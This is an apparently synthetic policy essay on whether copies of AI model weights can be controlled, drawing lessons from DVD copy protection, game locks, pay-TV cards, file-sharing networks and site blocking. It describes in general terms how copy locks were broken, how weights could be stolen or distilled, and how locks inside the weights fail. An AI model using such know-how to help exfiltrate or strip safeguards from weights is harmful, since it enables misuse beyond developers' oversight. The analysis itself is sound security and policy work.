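# Can copies of AI software be controlled? Evidence from past attempts to police software and digital files

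## What it would mean to control copies of AI software

Controlling copies of AI software means preventing or limiting the copying, sharing and running of the files that make an AI system work. People want such control mostly because they fear misuse. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards work only while people use a model in the form its maker intended. A person with a private copy can remove them, so public safety depends partly on who has copies of the most capable systems.

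Most of the evidence on what works comes from decades of attempts to control other software and digital files, because people have only a short history of trying to control AI software. Film studios put locks on DVDs, the US government required licences to export encryption programs, and police forces search for illegal images.

### The parts of AI software

AI software consists of program code, model weights and training methods. The code loads the model, passes the user's request through it and returns the answer, and much of this code is free for anyone to use. The code also sets out the model's architecture, which is the layout of its network of calculations. In a study of how to secure model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that an architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building, and that many employees have to know it.

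Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model does. A modern model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. During training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When training ends, the weights stop changing and are stored in an ordinary computer file.

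According to RAND's 2024 figures, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, or about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training. They still need computing power and the architecture, though they may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that a competitor with a copy can reuse the model, or sell access to it, at negligible extra cost. Theft also endangers people other than the owner, because many safeguards are built into the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

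Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare a trained model to a cake, because nobody can reliably recover the training data from the weights, just as nobody can take a cake apart and recover the exact ingredients. Someone with a copy of the weights can do some fine-tuning, which is further training that can add abilities or remove safeguards, but would need the original data to rebuild the model on a different architecture. On this view, a copy gives its holder the current model but little help with the next one. That is probably right for a hobbyist, but less so for a rich company or a state, which can gather its own training data.

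Training methods are the know-how for making a model, such as how to clean the data, which architecture to choose and how to refine the model after the main training run. They exist in code, internal documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call. Better methods make the next model cheaper to produce. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

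A method is still of little use to someone without chips, data and engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A copied weight file, by contrast, can be used the same day. Because weights are very expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy, controlling AI software mostly means controlling the weights.

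### How a copied file differs from a copied object

A digital copy matches its original bit for bit, so the hundredth generation is as good as the first. Making one takes a little electricity and some disk space, and it leaves the original in place. By contrast, a factory that copies a rival's engine needs metal, tools and skilled workers for every engine. Older ways of copying information were limited by lost quality, since a tape of a tape sounded worse than the original.

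That last property removes much of what makes physical goods controllable. A count will reveal a missing car or a missing kilogram of uranium, but the owner of a copied file still has the file and may never learn of the copy. If police seize one copy, other people still have theirs, and any one remaining copy can be used to replace all the rest.

Using a digital file requires copying it, unlike reading a printed book, according to a paper from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. To run an AI model, for example, a computer copies the model's weights from a disk into the memory of its chips. A rule that let people run a model on their own machines but never copy it would therefore contradict itself. Copy protection has the same contradiction, because it uses technical locks that are meant to let customers use a file without being able to copy it.

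AI models are large files, but size alone does not prevent copying. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that file in 8,000 seconds, about 2 hours 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of precision, halves the file size and cuts the transfer time to about 1 hour 7 minutes.

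Real files come out close to this. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of its model of that name, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a four-bit format, which works out to 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Part of the excess comes from scaling factors, which such formats store alongside the numbers. The download takes just under three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about a day and a half on a household line a tenth as fast. The file fits on one portable drive.

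RAND considers the large size of AI models an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice and block than a short document. The owner can also slow a theft by limiting how fast its servers send data out. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte model. Once a copy is on someone else's disk, the owner can no longer limit how fast it is transferred.

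### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted model runs on the servers of its owner or a licensed provider, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. Some services fall between the two, letting customers fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights. A hosted model can also become open-weight. Moonshot at first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, only through its own apps and programming interface. In November 2026 it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Such a change cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

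The owner of a hosted model can refuse a request, close an account, tighten the safeguards for every user at once or switch the model off. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's computer. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on releasing AI through controlled services, calls it "an uphill struggle" to impose conditions on software that runs on the user's own computer. The paper lists some technical remedies, including models that perform well only with a secret key and weights that lose their abilities if someone alters them.

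Even when a model is hosted, a developer with only a customer account can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads existing abilities and does not directly advance the best systems.

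Open-weight models often run on servers too. Willison reported that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when its weights came out in July 2026. A model of that size needs far more memory than a home computer has, so a user without a data centre has to rent from someone who owns one.

### Five steps at which control can act

A control point is a step that copying or use depends on and that is controlled by a few identifiable parties whom the law can reach. A copy goes through five steps at which a regulator might look for a control point.

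| Step | What happens | Who is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Making | A developer trains the model | The companies that can pay for training, and their suppliers of chips and computing |
| Holding | Someone stores the weights | Before release, the developer, its staff and its cloud provider; after release, anyone with a large enough disk |
| Passing on | A copy moves to a new holder | Download sites, internet providers, individual uploaders |
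| Finding | A would-be user learns where a copy is | Search engines, index sites, forums |
| Running | A computer loads the weights and answers requests | Cloud companies, providers that sell access, owners of large stocks of chips |

For AI, the number of people involved in these steps rises sharply once a model's weights get out. Until then, making and holding involve only a handful of firms with addresses and bank accounts. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Restrictions on making can prevent new models from being built but do nothing about copies of existing ones.

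Once a model is released, the law has to work through intermediaries. A download site can remove a model, and a copyright owner can send the site a takedown notice, which is a legal demand to remove a file. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the large sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. AI differs most from earlier digital files in what it takes to run it. Any cheap device can play a film or a song, but a leading model needs expensive chips, whose owners are easier to find than the owners of disks.

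### Four aims of control

People who call control of software hopeless and people who say it works often have different aims in mind. The strictest aim is that no unauthorised person has a copy. Even one unauthorised copy defeats this aim, because every copy is exact and can be used to make more. The aim is therefore close to unattainable once a file has reached the public.

A less demanding goal is to delay the spread of copies. A government may want a few years for defenders to repair weak computer systems or for laboratories to prepare countermeasures, and may accept that copies will spread afterwards. The delay becomes less valuable as methods of building AI improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a rival will need only an eighth as much after two years, and can build an equivalent model without copying anything.

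Control can also deter users even when copies stay available. People who want a copy have to search harder, trust files from strangers that may contain malicious code, and risk prosecution, so some give up. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and fake sexual images increase with the number of people who make them, so having fewer users reduces the damage. But deterring thousands of casual users would do little to prevent a catastrophe that one determined group could cause with the model.

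The most modest aim is to keep a model out of lawful business. Moonshot's licence for K3 is a private example. It requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company sells access to AI models and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. The clause doesn't remove any copies, but it affects firms with accounts, lawyers and something to lose. A state that banned a model could expect banks, hospitals and cloud companies to drop it for similar reasons.

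Every attempt at control, from the locks on DVDs to the export rules for AI chips, has to be judged against all four aims. An attempt can leave copies on thousands of disks and still gain years of delay, or it can keep every reputable company from using a program that anyone can still download.

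## Copy protection on DVDs and computer games

Film studios began selling films on DVD in the United States in early 1997. They worried about piracy because digital copies lose no quality. Before releasing their films, they insisted on a form of copy protection called the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them in 1996. CSS was meant to let licensed players show a film but not copy it, but it failed in less than three years.

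### How the DVD lock worked

In *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, Touretzky (2001) described CSS to a court in detail. CSS scrambles a film with a stream cipher, a formula that turns a key (here a 40-bit number) into a long run of random-looking bits. The studio combines these bits with the film data. Anyone with the same key can generate the same bits and subtract them to recover the film.

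The customer's player needed that key, so the studio put it on the disk under two further layers of encryption:

1. A title key scrambles each film file.
2. A disk key, different for each disk, encrypts the title keys.
3. Each of 409 player keys encrypts the disk key, so the disk carries 409 locked copies of it.

To play a film, the player software and the disk drive first exchange encrypted messages, which unlock the drive and set up a temporary session key. The drive encrypts the disk key and title keys with the session key so that nobody can read them as they pass through the computer. The player then decrypts one of the 409 copies of the disk key with its player key, decrypts the title key with the disk key, and unscrambles the film with the title key.

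Of the three kinds of key listed, only the player key was not on the disk. A DVD player works without a connection to the studio, so it had to contain its own key. Hardware players stored the key in a chip, and software players stored it in disguised form inside the program. The manufacturers' licences required them to keep these keys secret.

The designers had planned for leaks by giving different products different player keys. If a key became public, the studios could leave it out of future disks, though it would still open disks already sold.

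### DeCSS

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms took apart a licensed software player and found the algorithm and the keys. The player's maker, Xing Technologies, had failed to protect its key as the licence required, according to The Register (1999). The three wrote DeCSS, a Windows program that removed the scrambling and saved the film as an ordinary file. Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. An expert witness for the studios later downloaded DeCSS in seconds and decrypted a shop-bought film in 20 to 45 minutes, with virtually no loss of quality.

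The studios stopped using the Xing key, so players that relied on it could not open new films. But the CSS cipher itself was weak. In November, Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed how to work out the keys by mathematical analysis. A 40-bit CSS key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, puts its effective length at only 16 bits, or 65,536 values. By 2001, as Touretzky told the court, a computer could find a title key in less than a minute. Newer programs used no player key, so the studios could not stop them by withdrawing keys.

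### The lawsuit and the protest copies

The studios found DeCSS online in October 1999 and sent letters demanding its removal, but some websites refused. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted the program on the magazine's website. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans offering the public a tool designed mainly to get round a lock on copyrighted work. The studios therefore did not have to prove that Corley had copied a film.

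A preliminary order required Corley to take the program down. He kept links to other sites that had it and urged readers to post more copies, and by July 2000 his list had grown to nearly 500 addresses. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York banned him from posting the program or linking to it, in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. The appeal court upheld the ban in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Both courts accepted that program code is a form of speech, but held that the law could restrict what the program did.

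The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, compared the spread of DeCSS to a disease that passes from person to person, since everyone who received the program could pass on a perfect copy. Such a disease keeps spreading after doctors have found the first patient. He contrasted this with an outbreak caused by a poisoned well, which ends when the well is closed. Shutting down an illegal printing press similarly stops the supply of copies.

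Corley's lawyers argued that a ban was therefore futile. Kaplan admitted that this possibility troubled him, but answered that defendants should not escape an order by getting others to break the law too, and that a nearby wildfire does not excuse a person who threatens to burn a pasture. Those are fair reasons for restraining Corley, but they don't show whether the order made the program any harder to get.

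The ruling seems to have made little difference. Nearly four weeks later there were still many copies online, according to Linux Today's extract from *Salon*, and *2600* had replaced its links with a plain list of more than 200 addresses for readers to paste into a browser. In September 2001 Touretzky searched Google for css-auth, a similar program for Linux. The first 20 results led to 18 different sites. Nine held a copy and eight more linked to one. Six of the ten sites at results 101 to 110 also held a copy. Touretzky was testifying for a defendant in a related Californian case and wanted the program to look impossible to suppress, but anyone could have repeated the search.

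The lawsuit also inspired people to copy the program in protest. Touretzky, who taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, ran an online gallery of ways to express it. Contributors sent him a sung version, a 456-stanza haiku that fully described the algorithm, and a portrait of the film industry's chief lobbyist with the code hidden in the image. Two speakers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology seminar cut the decryption down to seven lines of code.

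One unusual copy of DeCSS was a prime number. A computer stores any file as a string of bits, which can also be read as one large number. According to PrimePages' *illegal prime*, Phil Carmody compressed the DeCSS code and read the result as a number, *k*. The program that unpacks such files ignores anything after the end of the compressed data, so he could add bytes without damaging the contents. Adding two bytes means multiplying *k* by 256² and adding a number below 65,536. Roughly one in a few thousand numbers of that size is prime, so at least one of the possible results was likely to be prime, and *k* × 256² + 2083 was. A longer version, *k* × 256²¹¹ + 99, qualified for a published list of the largest known primes, which gave people a reason to print it unrelated to DVDs. The law firm Pinsent Masons asked whether displaying such a number could breach the court order.

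None of this ruined the studios. Anderson writes that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. Sending a whole film to a friend still took hours on a home connection, and most people who wanted a film could buy it. The law was also easier to enforce against companies than against volunteers. Manufacturers needed a licence to sell players, but students in Paris and a group at a Swedish university published free players that decrypted DVDs without a licence.

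### Why a stronger cipher would not have saved it

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, argued that the scheme would have failed even with a good cipher. A player has to unscramble a film to show it. On a personal computer, this puts both the key and the unscrambled film in the memory of a machine that the customer controls. The customer can copy either one with a debugger, a tool for stopping a program at any point and inspecting what it is doing. The software maker can disguise the key, but in Schneier's experience this delays attackers by only a couple of weeks.

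Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient. With copy protection, the sender has to give the recipient the key while trying to stop that same person from making copies.

Few customers can use a debugger, and almost any lock will stop an average user, according to Schneier on Security's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*. But a single skilled attacker can write a program that lets the average user break the lock at the click of a mouse. As Schneier (2001) writes in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, "automation is more powerful than skill." DeCSS was such a program. Once three people had done the analysis, anyone could use it by picking a file and a place to save it.

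The computer scientist Dan Wallach (2001), in *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed*, went further and predicted that every attempt to restrict copying would fail. He did not think withdrawing leaked keys would help, because pirates could extract another key from another device. Honest customers' players, meanwhile, would stop working.

Schneier's claim does not apply if decryption and display both take place inside tamperproof hardware. The scheme then works because the attacker has nowhere to run a debugger. Schneier doubted that such hardware existed, and expected a good device to resist professional attackers for a few years at most.

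Sony pressed PlayStation game disks with deliberate errors that ordinary CD burners would not reproduce, and the console would not play disks without them. Wallach notes that owners got around this by soldering in a cheap chip that supplied the expected errors whatever disk was in the drive. They never had to extract a secret from Sony's hardware, because another chip could fake the signal the console checked for.

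Satellite broadcasters eventually did better, but it took years. They kept their keys in smartcards that subscribers put into a set-top box, and in the mid-1990s pirates were copying each new card within months. Anderson reports that by the middle of 1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. The broadcasters responded by transmitting small programs that ran correctly on genuine cards but not on forged ones. Later they built secret algorithms into the card's circuits. To copy such a card, an attacker had to trace thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants, monitored the rest, and took the main pirates to court.

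So secure hardware can work for a long time if few people have the means to attack it and the owner keeps repairing it. Broadcasters also had an advantage over film studios, which could not re-encrypt a copy of a film once someone had decrypted it. Broadcasters sent out new programmes every day under new keys, so a forged card could become useless overnight.

### What Denuvo gains for a game publisher

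Denuvo, a commercial protection system for PC games, is the best evidence that a software lock can be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. It builds its checks into the game's own code, which makes them slow to find and remove. Crackers have broken it within days for some games and only after months for others. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate how much money the lock protects.

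Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* describes Volckmann's study of 86 games that used Denuvo copy protection on Steam, an online games shop, between 2014 and 2022. In place of sales data, he used the numbers of user reviews and people playing. He compared games whose protection crackers had broken with similar games whose protection was still intact.

This comparison is fair only if the timing of a crack is close to random. If crackers first targeted games that were about to lose their audience, for example, the measured effect of piracy would include a decline that was coming anyway. Volckmann found that more expensive or better-rated games were not cracked sooner, according to heise online's *Games*. That makes the assumption more plausible, although crackers may choose their targets for other reasons.

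A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and after twelve weeks the average loss was close to zero. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, a first-week crack would mean losing $10 million, and a crack after six weeks $2.5 million. The loss shrinks because games earn most of their money soon after release. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at almost no cost, and might even gain customers who dislike it. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* also highlights the first of these points.

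These figures are estimates from indirect data. The games date from 2022 or earlier, so a publisher cannot use them to predict how long today's crackers will take to break Denuvo. The comparison also covers only games that had Denuvo, so it does not account for any customers who avoided those games because of it.

Even so, the study estimates the value of a delay that Schneier mentioned only in passing. He was right that software locks break, and he thought disguising the code gained only weeks, but for a game publisher a few weeks can be worth a fifth of the revenue.

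For a dangerous AI model, the value of a delay depends on how long the danger lasts. A game publisher loses almost nothing if its game is cracked after twelve weeks, because most customers have already paid. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a crack after twelve weeks would do nearly as much harm as one on the first day, unless defences had improved by then. Twelve weeks might be enough time to repair known flaws in important software before attackers can use a model to exploit them, but it is unlikely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

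### Locks built into model weights

Several research groups have tried to build locks into a model's weights, so that a copy is useless without a key. In 2020, Pyone, Maung and Kiya trained an image classifier on pictures whose pixels they had shuffled according to a secret key. In one version, the model labelled about 94% of test images correctly when the user shuffled them with the right key, and 20% with a wrong one. In the DeepLock method, also from 2020, Alam and colleagues encrypted every weight of a trained model. The model gave random answers without the key, and decrypting the weights for users who had it more than doubled the response time.

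Locks like these protect against a thief who steals the file but not the key, provided they cover the weights thoroughly. An attacker with just 2% of the training images could raise the pixel-shuffling model's accuracy by 20 percentage points through fine-tuning. In another scheme, AdvParams, Xue and colleagues disabled image models by altering only 23 to 48 of their weights, but an attacker who retrained the most influential weights restored accuracy to between 56% and 64%. These experiments all used small image models, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

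The locks fail against a customer who is allowed to run the model, for the same reason CSS failed. The customer's computer needs the key, and with DeepLock it also has to hold the decrypted weights in memory while the model runs. A skilled customer can copy the weights and post them, and anyone who downloads that copy can use it without a key.

Secure chips offer stronger protection. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode in which the chip can decrypt a model's weights without exposing them to the computer's operating system. This is Schneier's exception, and it suits models better than films because the weights can stay inside the chip while the model sends out answers, whereas a film has to leave the device as pictures and sound, which anyone can record. The customer could then copy the model only by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

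The history of pay television suggests that such chips would stop most customers, but that a few well-equipped laboratories might still break them. A leading model would be a more valuable target than a television channel, and some of the interested laboratories would belong to states, which the developer could not hire or sue. The developer would also be worse off than a broadcaster after a break-in, because Sky could make a forged card useless by changing its keys, whereas weights extracted from a secure chip will run on other hardware indefinitely.

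Keeping the chips in a guarded data centre makes an attack harder because customers cannot get at the hardware. Hosted models already work much like this, and software companies reached the same solution. Anderson describes how they learned that hobbyists with debuggers would always strip out their locks unless some essential part of the program ran where the customer could not copy it. They moved that part to their own servers and sold subscriptions. An open-weight release cannot use this solution because no essential part stays on the developer's servers.

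## File-sharing networks from Napster to BitTorrent

Once someone has broken copy protection, as three programmers did for DVDs with DeCSS, the damage depends on how widely the unprotected copies spread. From the late 1990s, file-sharing networks let people share such copies worldwide. Record companies and film studios sued the networks' operators and many of their users, and asked courts to close or block websites. Economists have since measured the effects of several of these actions.

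### Five things a sharing network needs

In November 2002, four Microsoft engineers told a workshop on copy protection that nobody would stop file sharing for good. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share digital files without permission. These included peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers pass files directly to each other, and also disks that friends copied for one another. The engineers made three assumptions:

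1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

It follows that copy protection cannot keep a popular file out of the darknet, since one broken lock or one early leak is enough.

The engineers also listed five things that any sharing network needs, and sorted the attempts to stop file sharing by which of the five each was meant to remove.

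| Need | What it means for file sharing | How opponents attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Someone puts new files into the network | Copy protection |
| Transmission | Copies travel to users | Pressure on internet providers, universities and employers |
| Output | Users have devices that play the files | Proposed laws to make players refuse files with a hidden mark |
| Search | Users can find a file | Lawsuits against the operators of indexes |
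| Storage | Copies stay available for a long time | Lawsuits against people who share large collections |

The engineers thought search was the only part of file sharing that the law could take away. Disks, fast connections and computers were getting better and cheaper for lawful reasons, but lawyers could find a public index as easily as users could. The engineers expected that if courts closed every public index, people would share within small groups of friends, relatives and colleagues. A popular file would still spread between groups through people who belonged to more than one, and encryption would hide the exchanges from outsiders.

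The Microsoft engineers expected more legal setbacks but concluded that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle." According to LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, little of their argument was new, but it reached a wider audience, perhaps because they worked for Microsoft.

The engineers' argument covers files distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. The argument therefore applies to an open-weight AI model from the day of its release, and such a model has no copy protection to break. The argument gives no reason to expect the weights of a hosted model to leak, because those weights are an industrial secret. File sharing also relied on people being able to use their copies easily, which is harder with leading AI models because they need expensive chips.

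### How lawsuits changed the design

By 1998, people were putting large collections of music on ordinary web servers, often at universities or companies. Search engines made the songs easy to find. Copyright owners sent letters to the operators and sued a few of them, and the sites soon fell out of mainstream use. Each site had one operator with a known address who controlled both the storage and the search.

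Napster started in 1999. Its servers held only an index of who had which song, and users copied the songs directly from each other's disks. Because Napster ran this index, the courts were able to order it to block certain searches, such as those for the band Metallica, and later to police its network for all copyrighted works. As the index shrank, users left, and because every user was also a supplier, those who stayed had fewer songs to copy.

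Gnutella, the next well-known network, had no central index. A user's program stored the addresses of a few other computers and sent them each search request, which they forwarded to their own neighbours. Nobody ran the network, and anyone could write a program that worked with it, so a court could not shut it down by giving an order to one company.

Gnutella was less decentralized than it looked. Most users downloaded files without offering any, so a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the content. Anyone who connected to these computers could see their internet addresses. Biddle and colleagues noted that lawyers could therefore identify and sue the biggest sharers, and that employers and universities could easily remove sharing computers from their own networks.

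Copyright owners also sued companies that distributed file-sharing programs. In 1984 the US Supreme Court had ruled that Sony was not liable for what people copied with its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the same court ruled against Grokster, which distributed peer-to-peer software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the difference was that Grokster had encouraged illegal copying, for example by marketing its program to Napster users. The ruling made it risky to promote piracy, but left people free to write and publish file-sharing software with lawful uses.

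### How BitTorrent works

Films were too large for most people to download from the early networks. BitTorrent, which became popular around 2003, made film downloads practical by having users send each other parts of a file while they were still downloading it.

To publish a file, a person runs a program that cuts it into pieces of equal size. The program calculates a hash of each piece, a short string of bits that changes completely if anyone alters the piece. It saves these hashes in a small "torrent" file, along with the address of a server called a tracker. A one-gigabyte film cut into one-megabyte pieces has about a thousand hashes, which take up only about 20 kilobytes in the original version of BitTorrent.

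A download then goes as follows:

1. The user gets the torrent file from a website and opens it in a BitTorrent program.
2. The program contacts the tracker, which replies with the addresses of other computers that are sharing the film. Together these computers form a swarm.
3. The program connects to some of them and learns which pieces each one has.
4. It requests the pieces it lacks, usually starting with the rarest, so that no piece disappears when someone leaves.
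5. It calculates the hash of each piece it receives and compares it with the one in the torrent file. If they differ, it throws the piece away and requests it again.
6. Meanwhile it uploads the pieces it already has, giving preference to computers that upload to it in return. This discourages the free riding that weakened Gnutella.

A swarm can distribute a file much faster than a single server can. Suppose a publisher can upload 10 megabits per second. Sending the one-gigabyte film to one person takes 800 seconds, so sending it to a thousand people one after another takes more than nine days. In a swarm, the publisher has to send each piece only once. If each of the thousand people can also upload 10 megabits per second, they could in theory all have the film in little more than 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real swarms are slower, but a popular file still gets easier to download as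 more people want it, whereas a single server gets overloaded.

The hashes also stop a film studio from slipping damaged pieces into a genuine torrent, though it can still publish a fake torrent under a film's name. Users therefore have to trust only the person who made the torrent file, not the strangers who supply the pieces.

The tracker was still a control point, since a court could order its operator to switch it off. From 2005, BitTorrent programs could work without a tracker by spreading its list over the users' own computers. Each program picks a long random number as its identifier, and each torrent has a hash of the same length. The programs whose numbers are closest to the torrent's hash keep the list of who is sharing it. To find that list, a program contacts the computers it knows with the closest numbers, and they send back the addresses of others that are closer still. A few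 steps are usually enough, even among millions of users.

Websites no longer needed to store torrent files either, because they could publish a "magnet link", a line of text containing the torrent's hash, and the user's program would fetch the rest of the torrent's information from the swarm. A magnet link is short enough to fit in an email or a forum post. The Pirate Bay, the best-known BitTorrent site, shut down its tracker in 2009 and switched to magnet links in 2012. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread through BitTorrent.

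By then authorities had very little left to seize. But users still had to find a link, and members of a swarm could still see each other's internet addresses.

### How fast enforcers would have to remove copies

Biddle and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how quickly files spread through different networks. Even without such measurements, a simple calculation shows how hard it is to remove copies faster than people make them.

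Suppose the number of public copies multiplies by *g* each day, and enforcers then remove a share *r* of them. If there were *N* copies yesterday, there are *g*(1 − *r*)*N* today. The number falls only if *g*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, so *r* must be greater than 1 − 1/*g*.

If copies double every day, enforcers have to remove more than half of them daily to reduce the total. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 40% a day leaves 1,200 after one day and about 6,200 after ten. Removing 60% a day leaves 800 after one day and about 107 after ten, and the last copy is gone after roughly a month. If the number of copies grows tenfold each day, enforcers have to remove more than 90% daily, but if it grows by a tenth, just over 9% is enough.

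The number of copies of a file does not keep doubling for long, because the people who want the file get it quickly. Removal is therefore hardest in the first days after a release or leak. Enforcers can also lower *g* by making copies harder to find, without deleting any.

Enforcers cannot remove private copies they do not know about, and people can use these to restart the spread. Suppose that people with private copies post five new public ones each evening, after enforcers have removed 60% of that day's total. The number of public copies then settles at 25 instead of falling to zero, because at that level the net daily loss equals the five new postings. If enforcers stop, those 25 copies grow to more than 25,000 in ten days. Enforcers therefore have to keep removing copies indefinitely, and anyone who knows where to look can still find one.

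### What closures and blocks achieved

A few copies can supply everyone, so enforcement is better measured by what users do afterwards. The best evidence comes from film piracy.

By 2012, much of this piracy had moved back to central servers, despite the legal risk. Megaupload was a storage site where people uploaded files and shared links to them. It held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut it down and seized its servers.

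Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, estimated how Megaupload's closure affected legal digital sales and rentals of films, using weekly figures from three large studios for 12 countries. If the closure pushed people towards paying, sales should have risen most where the site had been popular. In the month before the closure, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States.

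For each additional percentage point of Megaupload use before the closure, a country's digital film sales afterwards were 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Across all 12 countries, the studios' digital revenue rose by an estimated 6.5% to 8.5% over 18 weeks. The same comparison a year later, when nobody had closed a large site, showed no such increase.

One weakness of the overall estimate is that it depends on Americans having reacted in the same way as people in France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. Much of the visible pattern in sales comes from those four countries, but more than 60% of the films were sold in the United States, where few people used Megaupload. The estimate also includes the effect on other storage sites, some of which changed their rules after the arrests at Megaupload.

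Closing a site requires the cooperation of the country that hosts it, but local internet providers can stop their customers from reaching the site without that cooperation. British courts ordered six providers, with 98% of the market between them, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks removed no files, and people could get round them with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through another computer, often abroad.

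Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied all three rounds of blocking in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). The blocks applied to everyone they studied, so they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. For 2014 they had the monthly web visits of 24,620 people, but for the earlier rounds they had only averages for ten groups.

| Year | Sites blocked | Use of other pirate sites | Use of paid streaming by people affected |
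|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | Rose at other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
| 2013 | 19 | Fell at storage sites, with no fall at BitTorrent sites | Up 8% |
| 2014 | 53 | Fell | Up 7% to 12% |

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a new site. Most users of a single blocked site already know another, but when dozens are blocked at once, people have to search for a replacement, learn how it works and risk downloading malicious software, so some decide to pay instead. Fear caused by the large round of blocks seems a less likely explanation, because it should also have reduced visits to BitTorrent sites in 2013, and it did not. Visits to the storage sites did fall, probably because the blocks covered sites that had listed links to them.

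The rise of 7% to 12% amounted to only about one extra visit to a paid streaming site every four to six months for each person affected. The researchers also estimate that the 2014 blocks made affected people without a subscription 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to subscribe. They followed people for only three months after each round of blocks, and the 2013 result is less certain because it is based on ten groups. Under a more cautious statistical test, the probability of seeing such a result by chance was 8%.

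The film industry's trade association gives money to the university centre behind this research. Danaher said in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees the right to publish results from studio data whatever they show.

Most of the other studies that Danaher and colleagues review fit the same explanation. When German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular site that only listed links, new sites replaced it and legal viewing did not rise. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay caused no lasting fall in piracy. By contrast, book sales rose 15% after a company got pirate copies removed from websites and search results.

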